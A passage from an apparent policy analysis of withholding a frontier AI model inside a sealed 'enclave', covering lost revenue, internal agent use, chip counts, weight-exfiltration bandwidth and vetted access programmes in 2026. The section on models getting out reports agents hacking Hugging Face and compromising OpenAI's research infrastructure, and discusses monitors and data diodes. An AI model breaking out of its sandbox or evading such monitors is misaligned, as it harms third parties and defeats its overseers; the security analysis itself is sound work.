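The closest thing to an experiment on withholding came when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for everyone between 12 June and 1 July because of the government's export-control order. According to 赵, the withdrawal clearly slowed Anthropic's revenue growth in June. A rough ceiling on the direct loss is Fable's July share of spending, applied to Anthropic's July run rate for 19 days:

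$65 billion ÷ 365 × 0.114 × 19 ≈ $390 million.

That is about 3 per cent of second-quarter revenue. The estimate assumes that customers would have used Fable as much in June as they did in July, and that none of them spent the money on another Claude model while they waited. But it leaves out customers who held back for longer because they worried that the government might intervene again.

The episode is a poor test of the enclave scheme. Fable had been on sale for only a few days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. Customers knew it might return, and Anthropic had not prepared a new derivative to replace it. OpenAI was also delaying GPT-5.6 towards the end of the period, so customers who wanted a new flagship had fewer alternatives than usual.

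The GPT-5.6 delay gives another rough ceiling on the revenue lost. In the weeks after the launch, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35 per cent to more than $40 billion, 赵 reports. If GPT-5.6 caused the whole increase of about $10 billion a year, each week of delay cost OpenAI about $200 million. The true figure is probably much lower. Yeni Şafak mentions a fivefold price cut by OpenAI in July, which could have attracted customers by itself. Ramp's survey found that the share of American businesses paying OpenAI rose by only 0.23 percentage points that month, so much of any gain in business revenue must have come from existing customers. A delay also postpones many sales rather than cancelling them, because most of the customers are still there when the model arrives.

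Anthropic's monthly growth fell from 88 per cent in February to 4 per cent in September, according to calculations by Henry Blodget, a former stock analyst. Withholding Fable cannot explain the slowdown in the third quarter, because the model was on sale for the whole quarter. Mowshowitz blamed customers' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, the data-retention problem with Fable, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in summer. Anthropic noted this effect in its filing, and The Irish Times thought it unusual in a company growing so fast. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products was approaching saturation.

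Growth then recovered in October, when the run rate rose by $10 billion, or 14 per cent, after Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and cut the price of Opus. The investor Gavin Baker, in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's S-1 Draws Reactions* (2026), had predicted a surge because of the price cuts. Anthropic told investors that the new model did tasks 40 per cent more cheaply than its predecessor. It reassured them about falling prices by pointing to its growth after an earlier price cut, on a model launched in November 2025.

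Judging by October, a cheaper model can drive growth while a more expensive one plays a minor role, which is encouraging for the enclave scheme. But Opus 5.5 scored higher than Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' general index, so a developer that sealed its highest-scoring model would have had to seal Opus 5.5 that month, and would probably have lost far more than 11 per cent of its sales.

### An estimate, and how far it can move

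The direct loss depends on three numbers:

loss = annual revenue × share from the strongest model × (1 − share of that money which stays).

Take Anthropic's July run rate of $65 billion. Suppose the strongest model brings in 30 per cent of revenue, and customers move 70 per cent of that spending to the derivative. The loss is

$65 billion × 0.30 × (1 − 0.70) ≈ $5.9 billion a year,

or 9 per cent of revenue. Neither percentage is a measurement. Ramp's figures suggest that 30 per cent is high for Fable, but it is reasonable for a flagship that customers adopt as readily as earlier ones. Nobody has measured how much spending would move to a derivative, because no developer has withdrawn an established flagship and offered only a weaker substitute. (OpenAI's replacement for GPT-4.5 was not clearly weaker.) The table varies both numbers.

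| Strongest model's share of revenue | 90% of the money stays | 70% stays | 50% stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (Fable 5 in Ramp's data) | $0.7 billion | $2.1 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 23% (GPT-5.6 Sol in Ramp's data) | $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 30% | $2.0 billion | $5.9 billion | $9.8 billion |
| 50% | $3.3 billion | $9.8 billion | $16.3 billion |

Even the smallest estimated loss exceeds the $460 million from selling partners access to the enclave. If the derivative is six months old instead of newly distilled, the share of revenue at risk could be 80 per cent, the figure from Yeni Şafak. If 70 per cent of that revenue stayed, the loss would be $15.6 billion.

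If Imas is right, the formula leaves something out. Suppose 5 per cent of the spending on Anthropic's other models depends on having the flagship available. That adds

$65 billion × 0.70 × 0.05 ≈ $2.3 billion,

for a total loss of about $8.1 billion.

The effect on profit could be harder to bear. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of sales after serving costs in the first half of the year, and most of its other costs, including its long-term computing contracts, would stay the same. Losing $5.9 billion in sales would therefore reduce its profit by about $5 billion a year, or $1.25 billion a quarter, which is more than its operating profit in the second quarter, its best so far. Anthropic could afford this for a while, since it had about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June, before the share sale.

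A shortage of chips would reduce the loss, perhaps to nothing. In the earlier example with invented speeds, the large model earned about $14 per chip-hour and the small one $22.50. Earning $19.5 billion from the large model would take about 1.4 billion chip-hours a year, while earning 70 per cent of that from the small model would take about 0.6 billion. The developer could recover the $5.9 billion loss by selling the small model's output from a third of the chips it had freed. It would need enough extra customers for a cheaper model, though, and Ramp saw signs in July that businesses were reaching the limit of what they would spend. A developer without those customers could at least buy less computing at short notice. Anthropic's $5 billion of short-notice computing in the third quarter is almost as much as the estimated loss for a whole year.

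Anthropic would not mind losing sales to outsiders engaged in adversarial distillation, which it has been trying to limit. Asianet Newsable notes that the amended prospectus gives no figure for the revenue from such sales.

Losing revenue could also lower the company's valuation. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) put Anthropic's value at about 18 times its October run rate. If investors kept paying the same multiple, a 9 per cent fall in revenue would take about $135 billion off the company's value, more than it raised in the listing. But investors might pay a higher multiple for a company that had protected its most valuable asset from theft.

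Anthropic's managers would have more freedom than most to accept such a fall in revenue. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which the law requires to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A special share gives a company run by the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, so shareholders who disliked an enclave would struggle to force the founders to abandon it.

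### When rivals keep selling

The estimate of $5.9 billion assumes that no rival sells anything much better than the derivative. If one does, customers who need the best model will leave, and some will move their routine work as well, because using one supplier is simpler. Anthropic's customers are particularly free to do this. In the third quarter, more than half of those spending at least $100,000 a year used both its platform for building software and one of its own applications. Using both may keep some of them from leaving, but it also means Anthropic could lose several kinds of business at once.

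Suppose that only 40 per cent of the strongest model's revenue stays and that 10 per cent of all other revenue leaves too. The developer then loses

$65 billion × (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ $16 billion,

a quarter of its revenue. The 10 per cent is $4.6 billion, somewhat more than Anthropic would lose if one average member of its five largest customers left. If all the leading developers withheld their strongest models, customers would have fewer alternatives and perhaps 90 per cent of the money would stay.

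| Case | Strongest model's revenue that stays | Other revenue that leaves | Loss on $65 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals sell nothing much better than the derivative | 70% | None | $5.9 billion |
| One rival sells the equal of the sealed model | 40% | 10% | $16 billion |
| All leading developers withhold | 90% | None | $2 billion |

All the retention percentages are assumptions, but the order of the three cases is more dependable than the amounts. The third case costs each developer little, but it is unstable. If one developer began selling its strongest model, it would recover its own $2 billion and could win much of the extra $14 billion that another developer would lose. Each developer would therefore be tempted to sell whether or not the others did, and would worry that a competitor would sell first. An agreement among competitors to keep products off the market might also break competition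 law.

The lost revenue could grow over time, because lower sales leave less money for chips and research. Suppose a company with $65 billion in annual revenue would grow 10 per cent a quarter if it sold its strongest model and 7 per cent if it did not. After two years, its annual revenue would be $139 billion in the first case and $112 billion in the second. Yet the difference in growth would be too small to notice in any single quarter, given how much Anthropic's growth varied in 2026. Withholding the model could instead raise revenue if the company used it in its own research to build the next one sooner, and then released a derivative better than anything its rivals sold.

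Anthropic's statements suggest that it takes the second case in the table seriously. In February 2026 it removed from its safety policy a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) reports that in June the company said it would pause only if competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. Mowshowitz found the same position in the prospectus. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in September for the industry to slow down together, but the only step the prospectus commits the company to take alone is admitting outside evaluators.

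These statements are about developing models, but Anthropic's conduct in November suggests that it took the same view of selling them. A few days before its shares went on sale, it released Fable 5.2, which had lower prices and used the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5.2. Dianne Penn, who leads research product management at Anthropic, said that the company had responded to the call for a slower pace by testing for longer, and that "pacing is not like pausing".

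A government could make the third case more stable by imposing the same rule on every developer in its country. The American orders and requests of June applied to individual companies and lasted weeks, so they did not show how such a rule would affect sales. An American rule also would not bind Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Opus 5.5. As free and cheap Chinese models become nearly as capable as the American derivatives, fewer customers will stay with a derivative, and the $2 billion loss will grow towards $16 billion even if every American company follows the rule.

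## How many copies does internal research need?

A developer that stops selling its strongest model will still use it, and the loss estimates in the previous section are based on that assumption. The size of the enclave therefore depends on how much the developer's staff use the model. By the summer of 2026 they were giving it a lot of work, mostly through agents. An agent is a model working in a loop. It reads a task, writes a command, gets the result and decides on the next command, sometimes for hours without a person stepping in.

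### Uses inside the company

Much of the work is coding. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. Mint, citing the prospectus, gives 90 per cent for September. A working agent occupies part of a serving copy for as long as it runs. Before a change can be merged, an automated Claude reviewer checks it for bugs and security flaws, so a typical change uses the model at least twice.

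Agents also run experiments and repair the systems that run them. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time and found the cause in about two hours, which Anthropic says would normally take two or three days. Anthropic also had a group of agents work on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents, working in parallel for 800 hours in total, closed 97 per cent. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

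Teaching the derivative takes copies too, though that work can wait for quiet hours. Writing the ten billion tokens of teaching text from the earlier example would keep one copy busy for

10,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 per second = 1,000,000 seconds,

or about 12 days, so a dozen copies could do it in a day. If the student needed fifty times as much text, 100 copies would take about six days. Where the student writes and the teacher only grades, the teacher's share is lighter, because it only has to read.

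Models also grade other models in daily work. Anthropic uses Claude to judge whether its agents' coding sessions succeeded. It also checks every action before its agents carry it out, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. A smaller model could do much of this checking.

Each variant of the model normally needs its own serving copy. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay that asks developers to tighten security on their internal models first, lists several kinds, including versions without safeguards, which staff use in safety tests; versions that researchers have trained to misbehave so they can study the behaviour; and versions with extra ability in hacking or biology. Few people need most of these at any one time, but ten variants still take at least ten copies.

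### Thirty thousand agents

Anthropic said in September 2026 that its most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. It also measured how much of its AI research Claude "leads", using a scale designed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the "leads" level, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude worked at AL4 on 26 per cent of the research, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and at AL5 on none.

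OpenAI published comparable figures the same month. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the company's research organisation. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000 each. At Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, $600 would buy 12 million output tokens, close to the 10 million a day that the upload calculations assumed for each employee. Much of the $600 was presumably for text the agents read, which costs less per token.

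Both companies' figures are self-reported, and neither company named the model each agent ran. Some of the 30,000 were probably using cheaper models than Anthropic's best. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI abilities, reviewed a risk report Anthropic had published in February and found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. The same doubts apply to Anthropic's March poll of 130 research staff, whose median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

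A count of running agents is less prone to error than a survey, and it is the figure that matters for the number of copies. But an agent can be running without being very useful. At OpenAI, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

### From agents to copies

The number of copies follows from

copies = agents × tokens per second for each agent ÷ tokens per second from each copy.

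If each of the 30,000 agents writes 50 tokens a second continuously, they need 1.5 million tokens a second in total. A copy that writes 10,000 tokens a second can serve 200 agents, so the developer needs 150 copies. Agents on long tasks fill more of the chips' memory with their conversations, so each copy can serve fewer of them. If a copy writes only 3,000 tokens a second, it can serve 60 agents, and the developer needs 500 copies. All these speeds are assumptions, since the leading developers do not publish theirs.

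Real agents often stop writing while a test or program runs, and Anthropic's monitoring figures allow a rough check on the 50 tokens a second. Its monitor processed more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about one every 80 seconds for each of 30,000 agents. At that rate, an agent writing constantly would produce 4,000 tokens per decision, which is believable for a model that reasons at length before acting but high for one that mostly types short commands. At 1,000 tokens per decision, the total falls to 375,000 tokens a second.

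| Assumption | Tokens per second | Copies at 10,000 tokens a second | Copies at 3,000 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent writes constantly | 1,500,000 | 150 | 500 |
| Half the agents use a smaller model | 750,000 | 75 | 250 |
| Every agent writes 1,000 tokens per decision | 375,000 | 38 | 125 |
| Three times as many agents, all writing constantly | 4,500,000 | 450 | 1,500 |

The third row is probably the most realistic for the agents' writing alone, but it leaves out the time copies spend reading, including rereading long conversations as the agents work. The developer also needs spare capacity for busy hours, and copies for the variants, for teaching the derivative, and for agents on its other platforms. The number of agents is growing too. OpenAI's ratio of agent work to human work at least roughly tripled between late spring and mid-August.

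A company that wanted its strongest model to do this work would therefore need an enclave running roughly a hundred to several hundred copies. The enclave would be a working data centre rather than a vault holding a few files. Running that many copies need not undermine the scheme's security, since copies behind one boundary share most of their risks.

One site could hold 500 copies, which would take 32,000 chips at 64 chips each. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Anthropic rents, has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of power, according to a SpaceX filing cited by Augment Pulse, an investors' newsletter. The copies would fill about 15 per cent of it and, at the same power per chip, draw around 44 megawatts. Anthropic expected to have more than 3,500 megawatts of computing by the end of 2026, according to Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion*.

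The outgoing line is a bigger problem. At 1.5 million tokens a second and two bytes a token, the agents would write about 260 gigabytes a day. If all of it had to leave the enclave, a thief who controlled the line could send out a 5-terabyte model in 19 days, compared with 250 days if a thousand people were the only users. To keep the line narrow, the developer has to move the agents' work into the enclave, including the code, the test machines and some of the experiments.

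### Where the chips are now

Anthropic has bought computing from whichever companies could supply it. Tom's Hardware lists the main contracts from the prospectus. TPUs are Google's AI chips, and Trainium is Amazon's.

| Provider | Chips | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs, leased | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 |
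| Amazon | Trainium among others | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 |
| AMD | AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 |

A single provider's capacity can be spread across several sites. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Amazon ran a million Trainium 2 chips for Claude in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Most of the chips served customers, but Anthropic switched some to training in the evenings, when customers used less, and paused those runs during the day. Forkast also reports a six-year deal for 133 megawatts in Norway.

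Chips inside an enclave could not be included in this daily switching, though they could generate training data for the derivative when they would otherwise be idle. Anthropic also chooses among different makers' chips according to the job. An enclave would probably use only one or two kinds, because the developer would have to inspect each kind and the software that runs on it.

How much computing would have to move into the enclave depends on what the developer counts as research. The copies for the agents would take around 1 per cent of Anthropic's power. But Tom's Hardware estimates that customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, and that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion, or two-thirds. Most of that work would not need the strongest model's weights. But training that model's successor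 would produce the new strongest weights, so that run has to happen inside the enclave, and it is likely to be the company's largest single job.

Anthropic's computing suppliers also complicate an enclave. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic and supply its computing, but they sell AI models of their own, and Anthropic warned investors that these companies' interests might not match its own. A developer would be reluctant to keep its best-guarded file in a building run by a competitor's technicians. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic is moving from renting only cloud services towards dedicated data centres and chips it leases directly, which would make an enclave easier to arrange. Its fixed contracts would not be much of an obstacle while chips are scarce, because it could sell customers any computing capacity its researchers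 gave up.

### When models got out in 2026

Some of the internal models that an enclave would hold have already got past weaker barriers. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. After discovering that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs training jobs, then restored it with many more restrictions. It dated this response to 20 July. Anthropic's first warning to investors in its prospectus, as quoted by Mint, is that its models have behaved in unintended ways, including by "taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed".

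In mid-2026, the barriers around a leading developer's research systems did not reliably contain its own models. Those barriers were software on networks with some route to the outside. At a site with no such route, an agent that broke out of its software container would still be inside the building, but so would the weights, so an enclave needs strong internal divisions between the agents and the machines that store the weights. The July events are good evidence that developers have not yet built enclaves, but weaker evidence about whether a physically isolated site would contain agents, because the events did not involve one.

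Anthropic's monitoring figures show how much supervision a busy enclave might involve. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in August. Many may have been harmless, but the automated reviews sent about 50 cases a week to a person. A human team inside a sealed site could handle that many. Software would have to handle the thousands of blocked actions a week, and the developer would need to protect that software from the model it monitors.

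### What isolation would cost in speed, staff and tools

OpenAI's response to its summer troubles is the closest thing to a trial of moving a strong model somewhere more secure. After 20 July, its training by trial and error fell sharply while teams adapted to new restrictions, and it paused that kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August, after early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, it required staff to run Astra only in higher-security research environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The chips allocated to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

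By those percentages, the share of this computing that went to Astra-class models fell from about 25 per cent to about 11 per cent in a week. OpenAI interprets this as researchers finding other uses for the chips. An enclave would therefore waste little hardware, but staff might do much of their work on weaker models to avoid the inconvenience, and the developer would get less from the protected model. One week is a short trial, and some of the work may have returned once people learned the new system. The figures also cover only training experiments, so they do not show whether researchers stopped using Astra agents to write their code.

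Nobody has published a comparable measure of how isolation would affect hiring. *Closing the AI Security Gap* advises companies to survey their staff about how stricter security would affect the work they want to do and where they would do it, and suggests counselling and flexible working to make the security bearable. Most researchers could query the model from ordinary offices. Those who study or change the model's internals need the weights themselves, so they would have to work on site, under escort or in pairs, and some could not pass the vetting. A rival without an enclave could offer them the same work without these restrictions.

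Losing access to tools may be the biggest drawback of sealing a model, because much of an agent's value comes from the systems it can use. The engineer whose training jobs were crashing got an answer in two hours because Claude could work directly on the cluster. OpenAI says agents are especially good at troubleshooting its research systems. Several of its teams held sessions to help researchers with failing experiments, but as attendance fell, one team stopped holding them. A sealed model with no access to those systems could only advise a person, who would have to bring evidence into the enclave and take the answer out.

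Sending out only plans for weaker models to carry out, as the SL5 draft suggests, would avoid some of this. OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal share, which suggests the plans would be short. Suppose the strongest model wrote only a tenth of the tokens, for plans, reviews and the hardest bugs, and the derivative wrote the rest outside. On the assumptions in the first row of the copy table, the enclave would need 15 to 50 copies and would produce about 26 gigabytes of answers a day, close to the 20 in the original upload example. But the derivative would carry out nearly every step, and its small errors would add up over a long project, as in the earlier 20-step example. A better plan would help only where it removed steps or made them easier.

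## Can researchers, defenders and governments use a withheld model?

Security teams want to use a developer's strongest model to find flaws in their software before criminals do, scientists want it for research, and governments want to know how dangerous it is. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let approved outsiders use models and features that they kept from the general public. They did not build these programmes around an enclave, but a developer that used one would get the same applicants.

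### The vetted programmes of 2026

On 7 April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected them to search code for flaws, examine compiled programs and do penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. It argued that defenders needed a head start, and Willison (2026) agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*.

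By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from over 15 countries to the programme, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that for most partners a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need tools this strong, so the expanded programme reached only a tiny fraction of them.

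OpenAI admitted far more people, but mostly to milder versions. It started Trusted Access for Cyber in February and later announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members who verify their identity get existing models that refuse fewer security requests. Only the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without the source code. Access to that model started with a limited group of vetted companies and researchers.

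OpenAI set three levels of access for GPT-5.5. Anyone could use the model to review code and write patches. Verified defenders could also analyse malware and confirm that a suspected flaw was real. Authorised offensive work, such as writing exploits (programs that turn a flaw into a working attack), required GPT-5.5-Cyber and stronger checks on the user.

These levels left many defenders dissatisfied. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that they still faced high refusal rates from all the leading models. OpenAI then split vetted users of its Daybreak programme into two tiers: Blue for most defenders, and Red for people who write exploits or test live systems. On the set of sensitive hacking requests described earlier, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2 per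 cent for Blue users, hardly more than for the public. The Red tier's GPT-5.6-Cyber completed nearly all of them, compared with 57.3 per cent for its predecessor. Yet under the standard limits of ExploitBench, the public model with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber, so Red users were mainly getting fewer refusals, with extra skill only on some tasks.

OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6 Astra. The version it put on sale in September refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers got the full abilities. On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, at first for a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. That is a sensible priority, since OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems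 that summer.

Anthropic meanwhile opened its restricted models to many more people. On 6 October it replaced its single level of access with three and moved the Glasswing members into the top level. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and shows the programme as it stood at the start of December.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main permitted work | Users per organisation | Target time for a decision |
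|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

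Every tier includes Mythos, so an independent researcher with a paid account and a passport could apply for defensive use of a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April. Higher tiers require more proof. A penetration-testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs evidence such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw, and must attest that it runs background checks and limits its own outgoing connections. In every tier, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data, extortion and election interference, and by default it keeps users' data to look for misuse.

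Biologists waited longer for access than security teams. Fable blocks professional questions about biology and drug development, so Anthropic limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models while it set up a programme with the US government. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, life scientists could apply for access through a separate verification programme, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI also restricts its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind.

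### The US government steps in

Because of Mythos, the Trump administration decided it needed early access to such models. An early draft of an executive order would have made this access compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) reports that a draft asked for up to 90 days of access to each model before release and that companies had pushed for 14. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, called the president to warn that the order would slow American companies in the race with China, and the White House abruptly pulled back.

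Trump signed a milder version on 2 June, the same day that Anthropic widened Glasswing. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that three departments, including the Treasury, had 60 days to design the process. A developer may volunteer a model for evaluation, and officials measure its hacking ability with a classified test. If the model scores above a classified threshold, the government gets early access for up to 30 days and helps choose the trusted partners who get access next. *Trump issues executive order for 30-day voluntary review of advanced AI* (Gungor, 2026) quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing". Sam Altman said the order "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, thought a voluntary scheme was not enough and wanted the government to be able to block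 dangerous releases.

Ten days later the government in effect blocked one, using its power over exports instead. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and it received the export-control order on the evening of 12 June. An official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred access by foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company saw no way to comply except to switch both models off for everybody. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need ways to establish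 their users' nationality.

The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the jailbreak it reviewed was narrow, meaning it worked only in particular cases, rather than universal, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also said the jailbreak had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had an interest in playing the problem down.

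Government testing before the launch had not prevented the dispute. In the preceding weeks, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks were unavoidable and that universal ones would probably be found eventually. If the government meant to withdraw any model with a narrow jailbreak, such tests could never have satisfied it. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe models, but under a statute, with a transparent process and technical evidence.

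Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that the withdrawal frustrated security and technology customers just as Anthropic was planning to admit more of them. Mythos 5 returned to some American organisations about two weeks later, and Fable 5 returned to general sale on 1 July. Only about 20 vetted customers used GPT-5.6 while OpenAI delayed its full launch for the government.

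An order like the one of 12 June would stop an enclave developer's many foreign researchers from using the model. Foreign partners and the British institute's testers would also lose access, however well the developer had guarded the weights. Unlike a developer that had released its model, the enclave developer would lose no public sales.

### Ways into a sealed site

An enclave developer could give outsiders more or less of the model, as the table sets out.

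| Arrangement | What outsiders can do | Can they study the model's internals? | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished results only | Fix their own software | No | Outside material enters the enclave |
| Filtered queries | Test abilities and safeguards; use the model for their own work | No | An outside route to the model, and more outgoing traffic |
| Experiments run on request | Order measurements and retraining | Partly | Outsiders' instructions run beside the weights |
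| Visits to the site | Nearly everything the developer's own researchers do | Yes | More people near the weights and training methods |
| Copy on a government network | Everything, including secret tests | Yes | A second site, outside the developer's control |

Anthropic already uses the first arrangement. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users steer the model directly, and that a user who receives only a patch or a security alert can do much less harm. From 21 August, business customers could use a tool called Claude Security to have Mythos 5 scan their own code. The tool returns a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix. The customer then writes the repair with whichever Claude model it normally has access to, and a person has to approve it. Anthropic was also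 working with security companies so that their products could use Mythos in the same way.

Anthropic designed this to prevent misuse, but it would suit an enclave well because so little has to come out. Suppose each scan finds 50 flaws and describes each in 2,000 tokens. At two bytes a token, the report is

50 × 2,000 × 2 bytes = 200 kilobytes,

however much the model read and wrote while looking. Ten thousand organisations, fifty times the size of Glasswing, could each order a scan every day and the reports would total 2 gigabytes. The thousand employees in the earlier example take out 20. However, the customers' code has to go in, and an attacker could plant instructions to the model in it. The developer would also have to check that customers own the code they submit, since a list of flaws in somebody else's software is useful to a burglar.

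The developer can also do the defensive work itself, without giving outsiders access to the model. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to search open-source software and reported the flaws it found to the software's owners, including 81 new ones in the Firefox browser. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a report that a search of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, covered 948 potential issues and cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per issue. At that price, a developer could protect a lot of shared software from inside an enclave. It could not protect the private systems of a hospital or a power company without their cooperation.

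People who want to ask their own questions need a connection. Glasswing has about 200 members, and if each filled the 25 places that Anthropic allows in its top tier, 5,000 people would be querying the model. At a million tokens each a day, they would add

5,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 bytes = 10 gigabytes a day

to the employees' 20, and the time a thief needed to send out a 5-terabyte model would fall from 250 days to 167. If they used as much as the developer's own staff, they would add 100 gigabytes and the time would fall to 42 days. A few dozen partners would make little difference, but the thousands of individuals in OpenAI's programmes would soon make the cap useless.

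A connection would also bring back some of the danger of a public gateway, and it would need an exception to the SL5 draft's ban on outside connections. The one-way data diodes in RAND's 2026 design suggest a way to reduce that danger. One diode would carry questions in and another would carry answers out, with screening software at each, so an outsider could never open an ordinary two-way session with a machine inside. Checking the content of the messages would still depend on the screening software, which is imperfect.

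Filtered queries are enough for much of the testing that governments do, including measuring hacking ability and looking for jailbreaks. They are not enough for interpretability research, which tries to work out from the numbers inside a model how it reaches its answers. Those numbers, called activations, take up far more space than text. If every layer produces 10,000 of them per token, at two bytes each, a model with 93 layers like Kimi K3 generates

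93 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.9 megabytes per token,

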